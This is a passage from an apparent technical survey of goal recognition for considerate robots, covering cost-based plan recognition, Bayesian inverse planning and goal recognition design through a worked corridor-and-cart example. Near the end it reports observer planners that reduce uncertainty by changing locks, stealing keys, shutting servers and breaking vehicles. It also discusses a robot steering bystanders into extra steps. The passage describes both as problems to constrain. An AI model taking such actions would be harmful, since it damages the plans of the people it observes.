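The likelihood depends only on the best plan with the observed actions and the best plan without them, not on all the plans that might lead to the same goal. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives a likelihood of one half, although the assumption about costs alone would make it one quarter. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plan of each kind is unique or the two have different costs.

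An open floor doesn't meet these conditions. Of the 15 shortest routes from the person to L, 10 start with a step up. If people picked one of the shortest routes at random, the likelihood of a first step up would be two thirds for L and R, and 1 for M. The posterior would then be 0.43 for M and 0.29 for each of the others, a little closer to even than 0.47 and 0.27.

A small change in layout can also change the formula's answer abruptly. E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, describe a grid with two goals whose cost differences are 0 and −2, as in the corridor, and call the result "somewhat counterintuitive". They point out that moving both goals one column to the left would make them equally probable, because each would then have several shortest paths. The same happens in the corridor if door M is moved one cell to the right.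 The person can then start towards M by going up or right without taking a longer route, so all three cost differences are 0 and each door gets a probability of one third. Counting routes would still make M slightly more likely, at about 0.38, because four of its five shortest routes start with a step up.

### How often the planner finds the right goal

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six domains. In Kitchen, the recogniser has to infer whether someone is making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they take and the appliances they use. In Campus, it infers what a student is doing from their movements between locations. The other domains involve spelling words with blocks, carrying keys through a grid, delivering packages and attacking computer servers. For each problem, the researchers picked a hidden goal, generated a plan for it and gave the recogniser between 10%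 and 100% of the plan's actions. All goals had equal priors, and each result is an average over 15 problems.

The experiments used an optimal planner, which always finds the least-cost plan, and a fast one that stops at the first plan it finds. Each table cell gives the share of problems in which the true goal was among the most likely, followed by the average number of goals tied for most likely.

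| Domain | Possible goals | Optimal, 10% seen | Fast, 10% seen | Optimal, 50% seen | Fast, 50% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 100%, 6.0 | 0%, 1.7 | 100%, 2.2 | 54%, 1.2 |
| Keys in a grid | 7.5 | 75%, 1.4 | 75%, 1.4 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.0 |
| Server attacks | 15 | 100%, 1.8 | 100%, 2.2 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.0 |
| Packages | 10 | 90%, 2.3 | 60%, 1.8 | 100%, 1.2 | 100%, 1.2 |
| Campus | 2 | 93%, 1.3 | 67%, 1.3 | 100%, 1.0 | 80%, 1.1 |
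| Kitchen | 3 | 88%, 1.3 | 88%, 1.3 | 100%, 1.3 | 100%, 1.3 |

With the optimal planner, the true goal was always among the most likely once the recogniser had seen half the actions. After a tenth of the actions, it was still among the most likely in at least three out of four problems, though in the word domain it tied with five other goals on average. The fast planner failed on every word problem after a tenth of the actions. Those plans are only about ten steps long, so the recogniser had seen about one action, and overestimating a cost by two steps can easily reverse the ranking of goals. The fast planner took 53 seconds per problem, and the optimal planner took nearly 20 minutes. A third setting, in which the planner kept improving its plans for up to four minutes, was nearly as accurate as the optimal planner.

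These figures probably overstate how well the recogniser would support considerate behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner sampled the actions from the whole plan, so the 10% could include one of the last steps, which often reveal the goal. A robot that has to park its cart while somebody is still walking sees only the first steps. The tests also measure only whether the true goal ranks first or ties for first. They don't measure whether goals given a probability of 0.3 are correct 30% of the time. The robot's choice depends on the size of the probabilities, so a recogniser could get a perfect score in this table and still send the cart to the wrong place.

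### Faster recognisers

Calling a planner twice for every goal takes a lot of computing. E-Martín and her co-authors report that finding all the plans can take 15 to 30 minutes even for fairly simple problems, which is too slow for a robot that is trying to keep out of somebody's way. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, prove that finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as planning itself, and no known algorithm is fast on every problem. Faster recognisers therefore estimate the costs or skip computing some of them.

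When the person being observed is walking somewhere, the robot can use a simpler formula. Masters and Sardina (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, replace the cost of avoiding the observed steps with the cost of the shortest path to the goal. The robot can compute the shortest paths in advance instead of searching for detours. They prove that this gives the same cost difference as the original formula except when every shortest path contains the observed steps. That exception never came up in their randomly generated scenarios, and they argue that it is of little interest. In tests on 990 problems, the simpler formula more than halved the computing time and was sometimes 12 times as fast.

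The exception comes up in the corridor on the first step. Every shortest path to M begins with a step up, so the shortcut gives M a cost difference of 0 instead of −2, and each door gets a probability of one third. A robot that uses the original formula parks against L or R, and a robot that uses the shortcut goes to the far bay. Masters and Sardina also prove that the exception leaves the ranking of the goals unchanged, but only if the observed steps are a detour for every other goal, which they aren't here.

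Masters and Sardina go further and drop the path altogether. They take the remaining distance to each goal, subtract the distance from the start to that goal, and rank the goals by the result. This always gives the same order as their first shortcut, so a robot could work out in advance which destination is most likely from every point on the floor. However, the probabilities matched the original ones in only 35% to 58% of the tests, and where they differed, the average gap was between 0.02 and 0.04. A gap that small hardly matters for naming the most likely goal, but it can change where the robot leaves its cart if a door's probability is close to 0.3.

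E-Martín and colleagues avoid running a planner by building a layered graph of what the person could have achieved after one step, two steps and so on, and passing cost estimates from layer to layer. The estimates account for whether achieving two things together has a higher or lower cost than achieving them separately. To save time, they too use the lowest cost of reaching the goal in place of the cost of reaching it without the observed actions.

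*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. To put block R on top of block E, for instance, someone must at some point be holding R while nothing is on E. The recogniser finds the landmarks for each goal once, then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the person has reached. In one example, somebody is spelling *red*, *bed* or *sad* with blocks, and the observer sees them lift E off A and place it on D. They have reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for *red*, 5 of the 10 for *bed* and 5 of the 11 for *sad*, so the recogniser picks *red*.

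In tests on 15 domains, this never took more than a second. On the same problems, the 2010 method took up to about 1,200 seconds, the time limit. E-Martín's program took up to 355 seconds, although Pereira and colleagues report that it behaved unexpectedly in some of the domains.

Landmarks work less well when the observer has seen very few actions. On word problems with 10% of the actions visible, the landmark method found the right word 40% of the time when it returned only its best guesses. When it returned every word that scored within 20 percentage points of the best, it included the right one 86% of the time, but it returned nine words out of 20. On the open floor of the corridor, the only cells on every route to a door are the start and the door itself, so landmarks would give no information about the person's destination until they arrived.

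Meneguzzi and colleagues estimate the costs by working out how many times each action must occur in a plan, without working out the order. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. They compared their method with the landmark method and with Ramírez and Geffner's on 12 domains. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the goals that a method returned and the goals that fit the actions at least as well as the true one. An overlap of 1 means that the two sets are identical. These are the results for people who follow an optimal plan:

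| Method | Overlap, 10% of actions seen | Overlap, all actions seen | Average overlap | Average overlap with false observations | Average time without false observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.29 s |
| Landmarks | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.61 | under 0.01 s |
| Linear program | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.63 s |

For the fifth column, Meneguzzi and colleagues added random actions that the person never took, about one for every five real ones. Ramírez and Geffner's method tries to fit every observed action into a plan, including the false ones, and its accuracy falls by more than half. The linear program takes a rough estimate of the share of false observations as an input and can ignore that many. Without false observations, the linear program is only slightly more accurate than the older method. Meneguzzi and colleagues claim that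 it is twice as fast, but in their tables it takes about twice as long. The older method averaged 0.29 seconds in these tests and hundreds of seconds in Pereira's, so its running time depends heavily on the size of the problems and on the implementation.

### What these recognisers take for granted

All of these methods assume that the person's true goal is in the set of candidate goals. Meneguzzi and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of the problem, as do Pereira and colleagues. Their experiments always include the true goal, so they can't measure what happens when it is missing.

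The recogniser also has to know the starting situation, and Ramírez and Geffner's version assumes that the person knows it completely too. The model has to list the right actions with the right effects and costs, and each action has to have the same effect every time. In the corridor, this means that the robot and the person both know where the person started, where the walls and doors are, and that each move costs the person 1.

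The methods that compare plan costs assume that people prefer lower-cost plans. The 2009 method assumes they always do, while the 2010 method treats this preference as a tendency whose strength is $\beta$. The landmark method makes a weaker assumption, because anyone who reaches a goal has to pass its landmarks, however inefficient the route.

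## How does Bayesian goal inference follow a person step by step?

Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares whole plans, so every time the person moves, the recogniser has to send the planner a longer list of actions. Bayesian inverse planning, which comes from cognitive science, takes one action at a time. For each possible goal, it estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to make that move from where they are standing, then updates its belief about which goal the person has. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, compare this to vision, which reverses computer graphics by working back from an image to a scene. An observer similarly reverses planning by working back from actions to a goal.

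### From a goal to the next move

The recogniser first solves the person's problem for them, once for each goal $g$. For every state $s$ (in the corridor, a cell of the floor) it finds the value $V_g(s)$, which is minus the cost that somebody there can expect to pay before reaching $g$. It can do this by giving each cell a rough value and recalculating it from the neighbouring cells until the numbers stop changing. If action $a$ costs $c(a)$ and leads to state $s'$, the value of taking it is

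$$Q_g(s,a) = -c(a) + V_g(s')$$

The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

The sum runs over all the actions the person could take from $s$. Here the rationality parameter $\beta$ applies to single moves. With $\beta = 1$, a move that wastes two steps is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely as the best move.

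The recogniser applies Bayes' rule after each action, so the action probabilities multiply ($\propto$ leaves out the rescaling to a total of 1):

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

In Baker and colleagues' version, the values allow for mistakes the person may still make on the way. The corridor example is easier to work out if the value of each cell is simply minus its distance from the door.

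### The first step up, again

The person at (0,0) can go up, left, right or down. With equal priors and a $\beta$ of 1, a step up gives:

| Door | Value of up | Left | Right | Down | Probability of up | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −6 | −6 | −8 | −8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| M | −4 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| R | −6 | −8 | −6 | −8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

A person going to M has one good move and three that each waste two steps. A person going to L has two equally good moves, so they go up less than half the time. The posterior is close to the planner's 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27, and the robot again parks its cart against L or R.

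The likelihoods differ more, at 0.44 and 0.71 for inverse planning against 0.50 and 0.88 for Ramírez and Geffner's method, because the two methods divide by different totals. Inverse planning divides by the total for every move available in that cell, so a step up is compared with left, right and down. Ramírez and Geffner divide by the total for just two plans, so for M the step up is compared with only one alternative.

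This can change what the robot does. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, inverse planning gives L and R about 0.303 each, just over the 0.3 threshold, and the robot takes the cart to the far bay. With the same $\beta$, the planner's formula gives them 0.29 each, and the robot parks against a door. A designer who switches methods can't reuse the same value of $\beta$.

The beliefs move further apart if the person goes up and then left:

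| Method | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole observation (planner) | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Step by step (inverse planning) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The planner counts two wasted moves whether the person is going to M or R, so it rates the two doors equally likely. In inverse planning, the step up made M more likely than R, and the step left increases that lead. Stepping left is a bad move for either door, but someone going to R had two good moves to choose from, which leaves less probability for the bad ones. The robot parks against R under both methods.

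Multiplying in this way assumes that each move is a fresh choice that depends only on the goal and the current cell, which isn't true of a person following a route they chose at the start. Some recognisers apply the Boltzmann rule to sequences of actions instead. For example, the observer in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores a whole sequence by how efficiently it serves each goal.

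Once the robot has a table of values, each update takes one multiplication per goal. Filling the table is easy for a corridor, but *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls computing the best behaviour for every goal in advance "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems. The paper's program assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act and plan again, so it can also handle people who plan badly. It keeps a set of guesses, each a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the person does. It works out more of a plan only when the person has reached the end of it or strayed from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this often took orders of magnitude less computation than a method that solves for every goal.

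### Do people guess goals this way?

Baker and colleagues proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. The fullest test is in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Participants watched a dot move across a 17 by 9 grid and were told that it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, the grid had goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the way, sometimes with a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was.

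People use what somebody didn't do to infer their goal, as the gap in the wall shows. Goal B was in the lower right corner, and the quickest way there was through the gap. When the alien went around the wall instead, people rated B as less likely than when it took the same path around a solid wall. A step up is evidence for M for a similar reason.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models:

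- In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one goal throughout, and any detour is noise.
- In the changing-goal model, it may switch to another goal after any step, with a small probability.
- In the subgoal model, it may want to pass through some other square first.
- The last-move rule ignores everything except the most recent step.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point along it. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single goal up to four times, then judged whether it would go straight there from a new starting place or pass through a particular square first. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

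| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Next path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule does nearly as well as the changing-goal model on the first task because most of the animations are easy, and the difference comes from a few harder ones. In some of these, the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest step fitted A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the last-move rule gave the two goals about the same probability. When the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

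The third task needed a model with a different kind of goal, because the fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route and the changing-goal model explained a repeated detour as repeated changes of mind. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also best explained the paths they had seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what kind of goal someone has as well as the specific goal.

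The robot would have to make the same choice. In the 2007 version of the changing-goal model, a goal's lost probability is shared equally among the others. With a switching probability of 0.25 per step, which fitted the first task best, L and R each have a probability of 0.277 after the step up. Allowing for one possible change of mind raises this to 0.298, and allowing for two raises it to 0.311. The cart will be in the way when the person arrives, so the robot should plan for the goal they will have by then and take the far bay.

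These correlations are with people's guesses, so a recogniser that copied human judgement perfectly would also copy its mistakes. Nobody checked the guesses against the intentions of real walkers, and Baker and colleagues drew the paths themselves. They also raise the possibility that our mental models of other people are simpler than people actually are.

The best-fitting $\beta$ was 2 on the first task, 0.5 on the second and 5 on the third, so the experiments don't settle what it should be either. Before the second task, participants heard that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led them to expect more erratic behaviour.

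### Where the priors come from

The corridor calculations gave each door a prior probability of one third. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) reports that most research on goal recognition also uses equal priors, although the formulas allow unequal ones. Equal priors ignore what a recogniser could learn from meeting the same people repeatedly, as a robot that works in one building does every day.

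Gusmão and colleagues learn the prior by counting. If $n_G$ is the number of past occasions on which the recogniser counted goal $G$, then

$$P(G) = \frac{k + n_G}{k\,|\mathcal{G}| + \sum_{G'} n_{G'}}$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of goals in the hypothesis set and $k$ is a number of imaginary occasions added to each goal. They set $k$ to 1. Without it, a goal that nobody has pursued yet would have a prior of 0, and no amount of walking towards a door can raise a probability of 0.

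Suppose the robot has seen this person walk to L seven times, to M twice and to R once. The priors for L, M and R are then 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. After the person takes a step up, the posteriors are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. The same step made M the most likely goal when the robot had no information about the person, but with these priors L remains the most likely, and the robot parks against R.

Gusmão and colleagues tested learned priors on four of the domains that Ramírez and Geffner had used, with ten practice occasions for each possible goal. The person either always had the same goal or had a favourite that they chose half the time. The table shows how often the true goal was among the most likely when the recogniser had seen a tenth of the actions.

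| Domain | Equal priors | Learned, always the same goal | Learned, favourite half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 22% | 68% | 44% |
| Keys in a grid | 71% | 99% | 73% |
| Server attacks | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Packages | 62% | 100% | 80% |

Learned priors help most when a robot must decide early, but they can also hurt. On the word problems, when the recogniser saw every action, it always ranked the right goal among the most likely with equal priors, but did so only 66% of the time with learned priors that favoured one goal. It named an average of 1.5 goals as most likely with equal priors and a single goal with learned ones. The learned prior was probably breaking ties in favour of a habit when the person was doing something else.

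The learned probabilities were also rough. When a tenth of the actions were visible and one goal was a favourite, the largest error in the prior averaged between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the domain. That is enough to move a door's probability across the 0.3 threshold.

During practice, Gusmão and colleagues counted an occasion only if the recogniser's guesses included the true goal, so somebody had to know that goal. The cart robot can learn the true goal by watching which door the person opens, unless the cart is blocking the door they want. A person who wanted R and found it blocked might leave through M, and the robot would record a walk to M. R would then look even less popular, and the robot would be more likely to block it next time.

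### Language models as parts of the calculation

Bayesian goal inference requires someone to specify the states, actions, costs and goals in advance. This is easy for a grid but hard for a kitchen, so researchers have started to use language models to supply the missing parts.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that answers questions about what the people in a scene want or believe. A language model picks out the relevant facts, suggests a few possible goals or beliefs, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. The program discards unlikely suggestions and combines the rest using Bayes' rule. It starts with the most recent moment. If the answer isn't good enough, it looks further back or adds another mental variable, such as a belief. Zhang and colleagues report that the program consistently matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

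What counts as a good enough answer is a problem for a considerate agent. The program scores a model of the person by

$$U = -H - \alpha \times (\text{number of mental variables})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and $\alpha$ sets the price of a more complicated model. The posterior after one step up has an entropy of 1.07. A model of equal size that gave M 0.90 and the other doors 0.05 each would have an entropy of 0.39 and a better score, whether or not the person was going to M. This makes sense for a program that has to name one answer. A robot deciding which doors to leave open could lose the doubt that would have sent it to the far bay.

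Other researchers use a language model only to estimate the likelihood. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model estimates how likely each action would be if a given hypothesis were true, and the study compares the resulting conclusions to an exact Bayesian calculation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes training a small model on how people with known goals and beliefs act, then using it to steer a larger model that produces the action probabilities.

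In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds something with a person whose target it doesn't know. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, and a second model call rates how well their actual behaviour fits. That rating serves as the likelihood. It has to reflect more than whether the behaviour makes sense, because a step up makes sense for all three doors, and a rating based only on that would leave each at one third. In inverse planning, M becomes the most probable door because a person going there had no other good move.

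The inference therefore depends on the list of other moves the person could have made, and outside a grid the observer isn't given that list. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model proposes the alternatives to compare an action with. Even in the corridor, if the person can also stand still for a moment, at a cost of 1, the posterior after a step up changes from 0.28, 0.45 and 0.28 to 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29.

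*MindZero* (2026) replaces the explicit calculation with a model trained to produce the hypotheses and their probabilities directly, because planning for every hypothesis is slow and there may be infinitely many of them. This is attractive for a robot that has to decide while somebody is still walking. But if the model gives a door the wrong probability, the designer has no prior, cost or $\beta$ to correct.

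## What happens when the first steps fit several goals?

Before the person in the corridor moves, all three doors are equally likely, so the robot takes its cart to the far bay, at a cost of 4. Then the person takes one step up. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the probabilities of L and R drop to 0.27 each, below the 0.3 threshold. Parking against L now has a cost of 1 + 10 × 0.266 = 3.66, which is less than 4, so the robot parks there. If the person was going to L, the robot has blocked their door.

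If the model is accurate, about 27 out of every 100 people who take that step are going to L. The robot accepts that risk when it parks, so nobody has made a mistake.

Early steps are often this ambiguous, as the six-way ties in Ramírez and Geffner's word-spelling tests showed. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, call ambiguity a major obstacle and describe two ways researchers have tried to resolve it. One is to assume that the person wants whichever goal is easiest to reach, which in the corridor is always M. The other is to assume that the person wants the goal that would be worst for the observer. A considerate robot would have to assume instead that the person wants the goal that would be worst for them to lose, but the three doors are equally important, so this rule can't choose between them.

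With a caring coefficient of 10, a 27% risk counts for slightly less than the 3 extra steps to the bay. Parking against L is therefore the right choice by the robot's own standard if it must choose a parking place now, but it could also wait.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose that one more step of delay adds a penalty of 1 and reveals where the person is going. The robot then parks against a door they don't want, which adds another 1. The total penalty is 2 instead of 3.66, and the person can still use the door they want.

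That is the best case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a similar planning method, which treats a robot as uncertain now and fully certain one step later, and calls this "in general, an optimistic approximation". The approximation is exact if people with different goals take visibly different actions. In the corridor they may not, because a second step up also fits all three doors.

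A more realistic estimate assumes that each person picks one of the shortest routes to their door at random. Someone going to L may then walk up as far as M and turn left there. Once the person steps left or right, the robot can tell which door they are going to, since people going to M only walk up. The table shows what the robot should expect if the person keeps going up.

| Steps up so far | Probability of L (same for R) | Cost of parking now | Cost of waiting one step, then choosing the best action |
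|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 2.43 | 2.48 |

The robot should wait until the person turns or has taken three steps up, and then park. This saves the robot only 0.23 on average, much less than the 1.66 of the best case, but it cuts the risk of closing the door the person wants from 29% to 9%. The robot waits an average of 1.8 extra steps, and nearly all the benefit goes to the person.

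The robot also needs a recogniser that can use the extra steps as evidence. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the probabilities of L and R each stay at 0.27 after a second and third step up, because the lowest costs with and without the observed steps don't change. A robot using this formula could wait and still learn nothing more about the goal until the person turned.

### When waiting fails

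Random routes are a favourable assumption, because many of them turn early. If people dislike corners, somebody going to L either walks left first and then up, or goes up all the way and turns at M. If half do each, L and R have a probability of 0.25 each after one step up, and those probabilities don't change over the next three steps. The robot would have to wait until the person reached M to see whether they opened the door or turned. Waiting would delay it by four steps and bring the total cost to 5, compared with 3.5 for parking at once. The robot should therefore park at once, although one person in four will be heading for the door it chose.

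Waiting also fails if the robot runs out of time. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Robot Goalkeeping via Monotone Optimal Stopping*, studied this with a four-legged robot that guards a goal. Before the kick, the robot has the most time to move but doesn't know where the ball will go. By the time it is certain, it may be unable to reach the corner. Zhang and colleagues trained a controller to make saves and then compared rules for when to launch it. These are the percentages of shots saved in simulation:

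| When the robot starts to move | All shots | Far corners | Shots whose early signs mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ball is kicked | 35.0 | 4.8 | 32.4 |
| When its prediction is confident enough | 60.7 | 47.2 | 43.8 |
| From the beginning | 66.6 | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| When acting is worth more than one more observation | 74.4 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| With the true target known | 81.6 | 67.6 | 86.0 |

The robot did worse when it waited for a set level of confidence than when it didn't wait at all. That rule doesn't account for how much time is left, so the robot sometimes becomes confident too late to use what it has learned. Among the rules that weren't given the target, the best one compared acting now with waiting for one more observation, as in the last two columns of the corridor table.

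The robot also kept watching after it started to move and could change direction, so misleading early signs did less damage. Unlike a shooter, who tries to deceive the goalkeeper, a bystander isn't trying to mislead the robot, so the corridor should be easier in that respect. But a cart robot that commits to a parking place and stops watching can't correct itself.

### How far someone can walk before their goal shows

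People's goals are harder to infer in some places than in others. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed measuring this with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take on a shortest route to one goal while their path still fits a shortest route to another. If the person is on a shortest route, an observer who has seen more steps than that can identify the goal.

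Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, each six moves away. Passengers can walk up for four moves before they have to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. It is also 4 in the corridor, where four moves is the whole distance to M.

Keren and colleagues compute the number by giving a planner two imaginary walkers who start together and head for different goals. The planner counts a move made together as slightly shorter than a move made apart, but the difference is too small to make a detour worthwhile. It therefore keeps the walkers together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the number is how many steps they take before they split. With more than two goals, the planner does this for every pair and takes the largest result.

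A designer can then change the building. In the airport, a single barrier reduces the number of steps that can fit both goals from 4 to 0 without making either exit farther away. The corridor without door M has the same distances, and blocking the first move up is enough there. People then have to start left to reach L and right to reach R.

With M there, that barrier would add two moves to the walk to M. Keren and colleagues don't allow changes that make any goal take more moves to reach. Two screens along the sides of the middle column would work, because everybody would have to choose a direction on the first step and no door would be farther away. On planning benchmarks with a 30-minute limit, their program found an acceptable improvement in 47% of the problems about carrying keys through a grid, but in only 9% of the word-spelling problems.

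These changes inconvenience bystanders. The screens leave only 5 of the 15 shortest routes to L, so they break the plans of two thirds of the people who had picked one of them at random. Klassen and colleagues would count each broken plan as a policy side effect. Somebody who wants to cross from L to R would also have to walk around both screens. Keren and colleagues' rule doesn't account for this detour because it covers only people who start at the entrance.

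Worst-case distinctiveness does not measure how common the worst case is. Only 1 in 15 of the shortest routes to L goes straight up to M. The measure also assumes that people take shortest routes, although Keren and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extend it to people who don't. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) tested the assumption by assigning online workers a goal in small mazes and recording how they got there. A program had redesigned some mazes on the assumption that people always take a shortest path, and others using a model of behaviour learned from people. Real people's paths to different goals overlapped less in the mazes designed with the learned model.

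Masters and Sardina's radius of maximum probability measures the same problem starting from the goal. It is the distance from a goal within which that goal is certain to rank first, whatever route the person has taken. Their rule ranks goals by remaining distance minus distance from the start. Under this rule, L is certain to rank first only within one cell of the door. M has no such zone, because a person standing at M could equally be on the way to L or R. A robot that waits for one door to rank first may have to wait until the person is almost there.

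### Going to look

The robot can move to a place where it will learn more instead of waiting where it is. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, point out that most recognisers are designed for an observer who watches continuously and without effort, and has no other work. A robot in a home has its own tasks, so it has to decide how much effort to spend on finding out what others want.

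*Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) uses a planner to choose what to check. In the paper's example, the police are following a fugitive who may leave a city by plane, train or bus. The planner looks for landmarks that few of the possible goals share, such as a library that is on the way to the airport but not to either station, and sends a drone there. Seeing the fugitive at the library rules out the stations.

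Shvo and McIlraith tested this in simulation on seven domains. In a grid with locked doors, after a fifth of the person's actions, the active observer still had 10% of the wrong goals on its list, compared with 80% for a passive one. The active observer settled on the right goal earlier in all seven domains. The simulations left out the time the checks would take, though a robot that has to cross the building to get a better view may arrive too late. The simulated people also always followed optimal plans.

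An observer can also harm the people it is trying to understand. When Shvo and McIlraith let the observer change locks, steal keys, shut down servers and break vehicles, the planner often reduced uncertainty by making some goals impossible. They therefore define a non-intervening observer plan, which leaves every plan for every candidate goal possible. This is stricter than requiring only that the goals stay reachable.

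To enforce it, they remove any observer action that creates or destroys a landmark of a candidate goal. On an open floor, this allows actions that the definition forbids. If the landmarks describe only where the person must be at some point, a cart at (0,2) affects none of them, because people can walk around it. But the cart still breaks any plan whose route runs through that cell.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot steer people towards situations in which their next move reveals their goal. In the corridor, the robot could briefly push its cart into (0,2) just after the person steps to (0,1). A person going to L would then step left, one going to R would step right, and one going to M could go either way. Whichever way they turned, the robot could safely close the door on the other side, at a total cost of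 2.

Anyone going to M, the most likely door, would have to walk two extra steps so that the robot could tell which door they were heading for. The robot's objective doesn't count those steps, because M still opens. A teammate may accept such a nudge because both gain from it, but a bystander gets little in return.

### Moves that can be undone

A robot that can't wait can still choose a reversible action. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, argues that when an agent is slightly uncertain, an action it can undo may be worth trying, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. *Vision* (2026), on assistants that offer unrequested help, lists choosing a reversible alternative as one response to uncertainty, along with suggesting, asking, watching and staying silent. It argues that the choice should depend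 on what the assistant doesn't know and whether it is likely to find out through further interaction.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot parks the cart against L but keeps working nearby, and moves the cart to R for an additional cost of 1 if the person turns left. The expected cost is 1 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.27, lower than the cost of 2 for waiting a step to learn which way the person is going. The person also loses nothing, as long as the robot moves the cart in time.

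If the robot has to stand idle beside the cart, each step of delay counts against it, and the advantage of waiting soon disappears. If it leaves, a move it could have undone becomes permanent. While it is unsure of the person's goal, it should therefore do the work that rules out no options or that it can still undo, and leave the rest until the person's actions make the goal clearer.

The objective that Alamdari and colleagues designed would not teach a robot all of this, because it rewards the robot only for the state it leaves behind. The robot would lose no reward if the person reached L while the cart was there, gave up and went home, and the robot moved the cart afterward.

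### Asking

The robot could also ask the person where they are going, but an agent that cares about bystanders has to count the interruption too. After one step up, parking against L has an expected cost of 1 + 10 × 0.27. If being stopped is a fraction $x$ as bad for the person as losing their door, asking has an expected cost of $1 + 10x$. Ignoring its own time, the robot should ask when $x$ is below 0.27. A quick question to someone out for a stroll is easily below that, but stopping someone who is running to catch a train may not be.

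Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares asking a clarifying question with acting immediately, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It uses a language model to propose what the user might mean, simulates possible answers to a question, and estimates how much better it could act after each one. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering.

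They object to the more common method of asking whatever reduces uncertainty most until the assistant is confident enough. In the corridor, for example, after one step up, "Are you going to M?" is the yes-or-no question that removes the most uncertainty, 1.00 bit compared with 0.84 for "Are you going to L?" But if the answer is no, L and R are equally likely and the robot has to go to the bay, so its expected cost after the answer is 2.6. If it asks about L, the cost is always 1, because it can park against R if the answer is yes and against L if the answer is no, even if it still doesn't know whether the person wants M or R.

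In tests on household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant also did better than one that always asked. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Similarly, a person in the corridor who finds the cart in front of L can tell the robot to move it, but only if the robot is still there.

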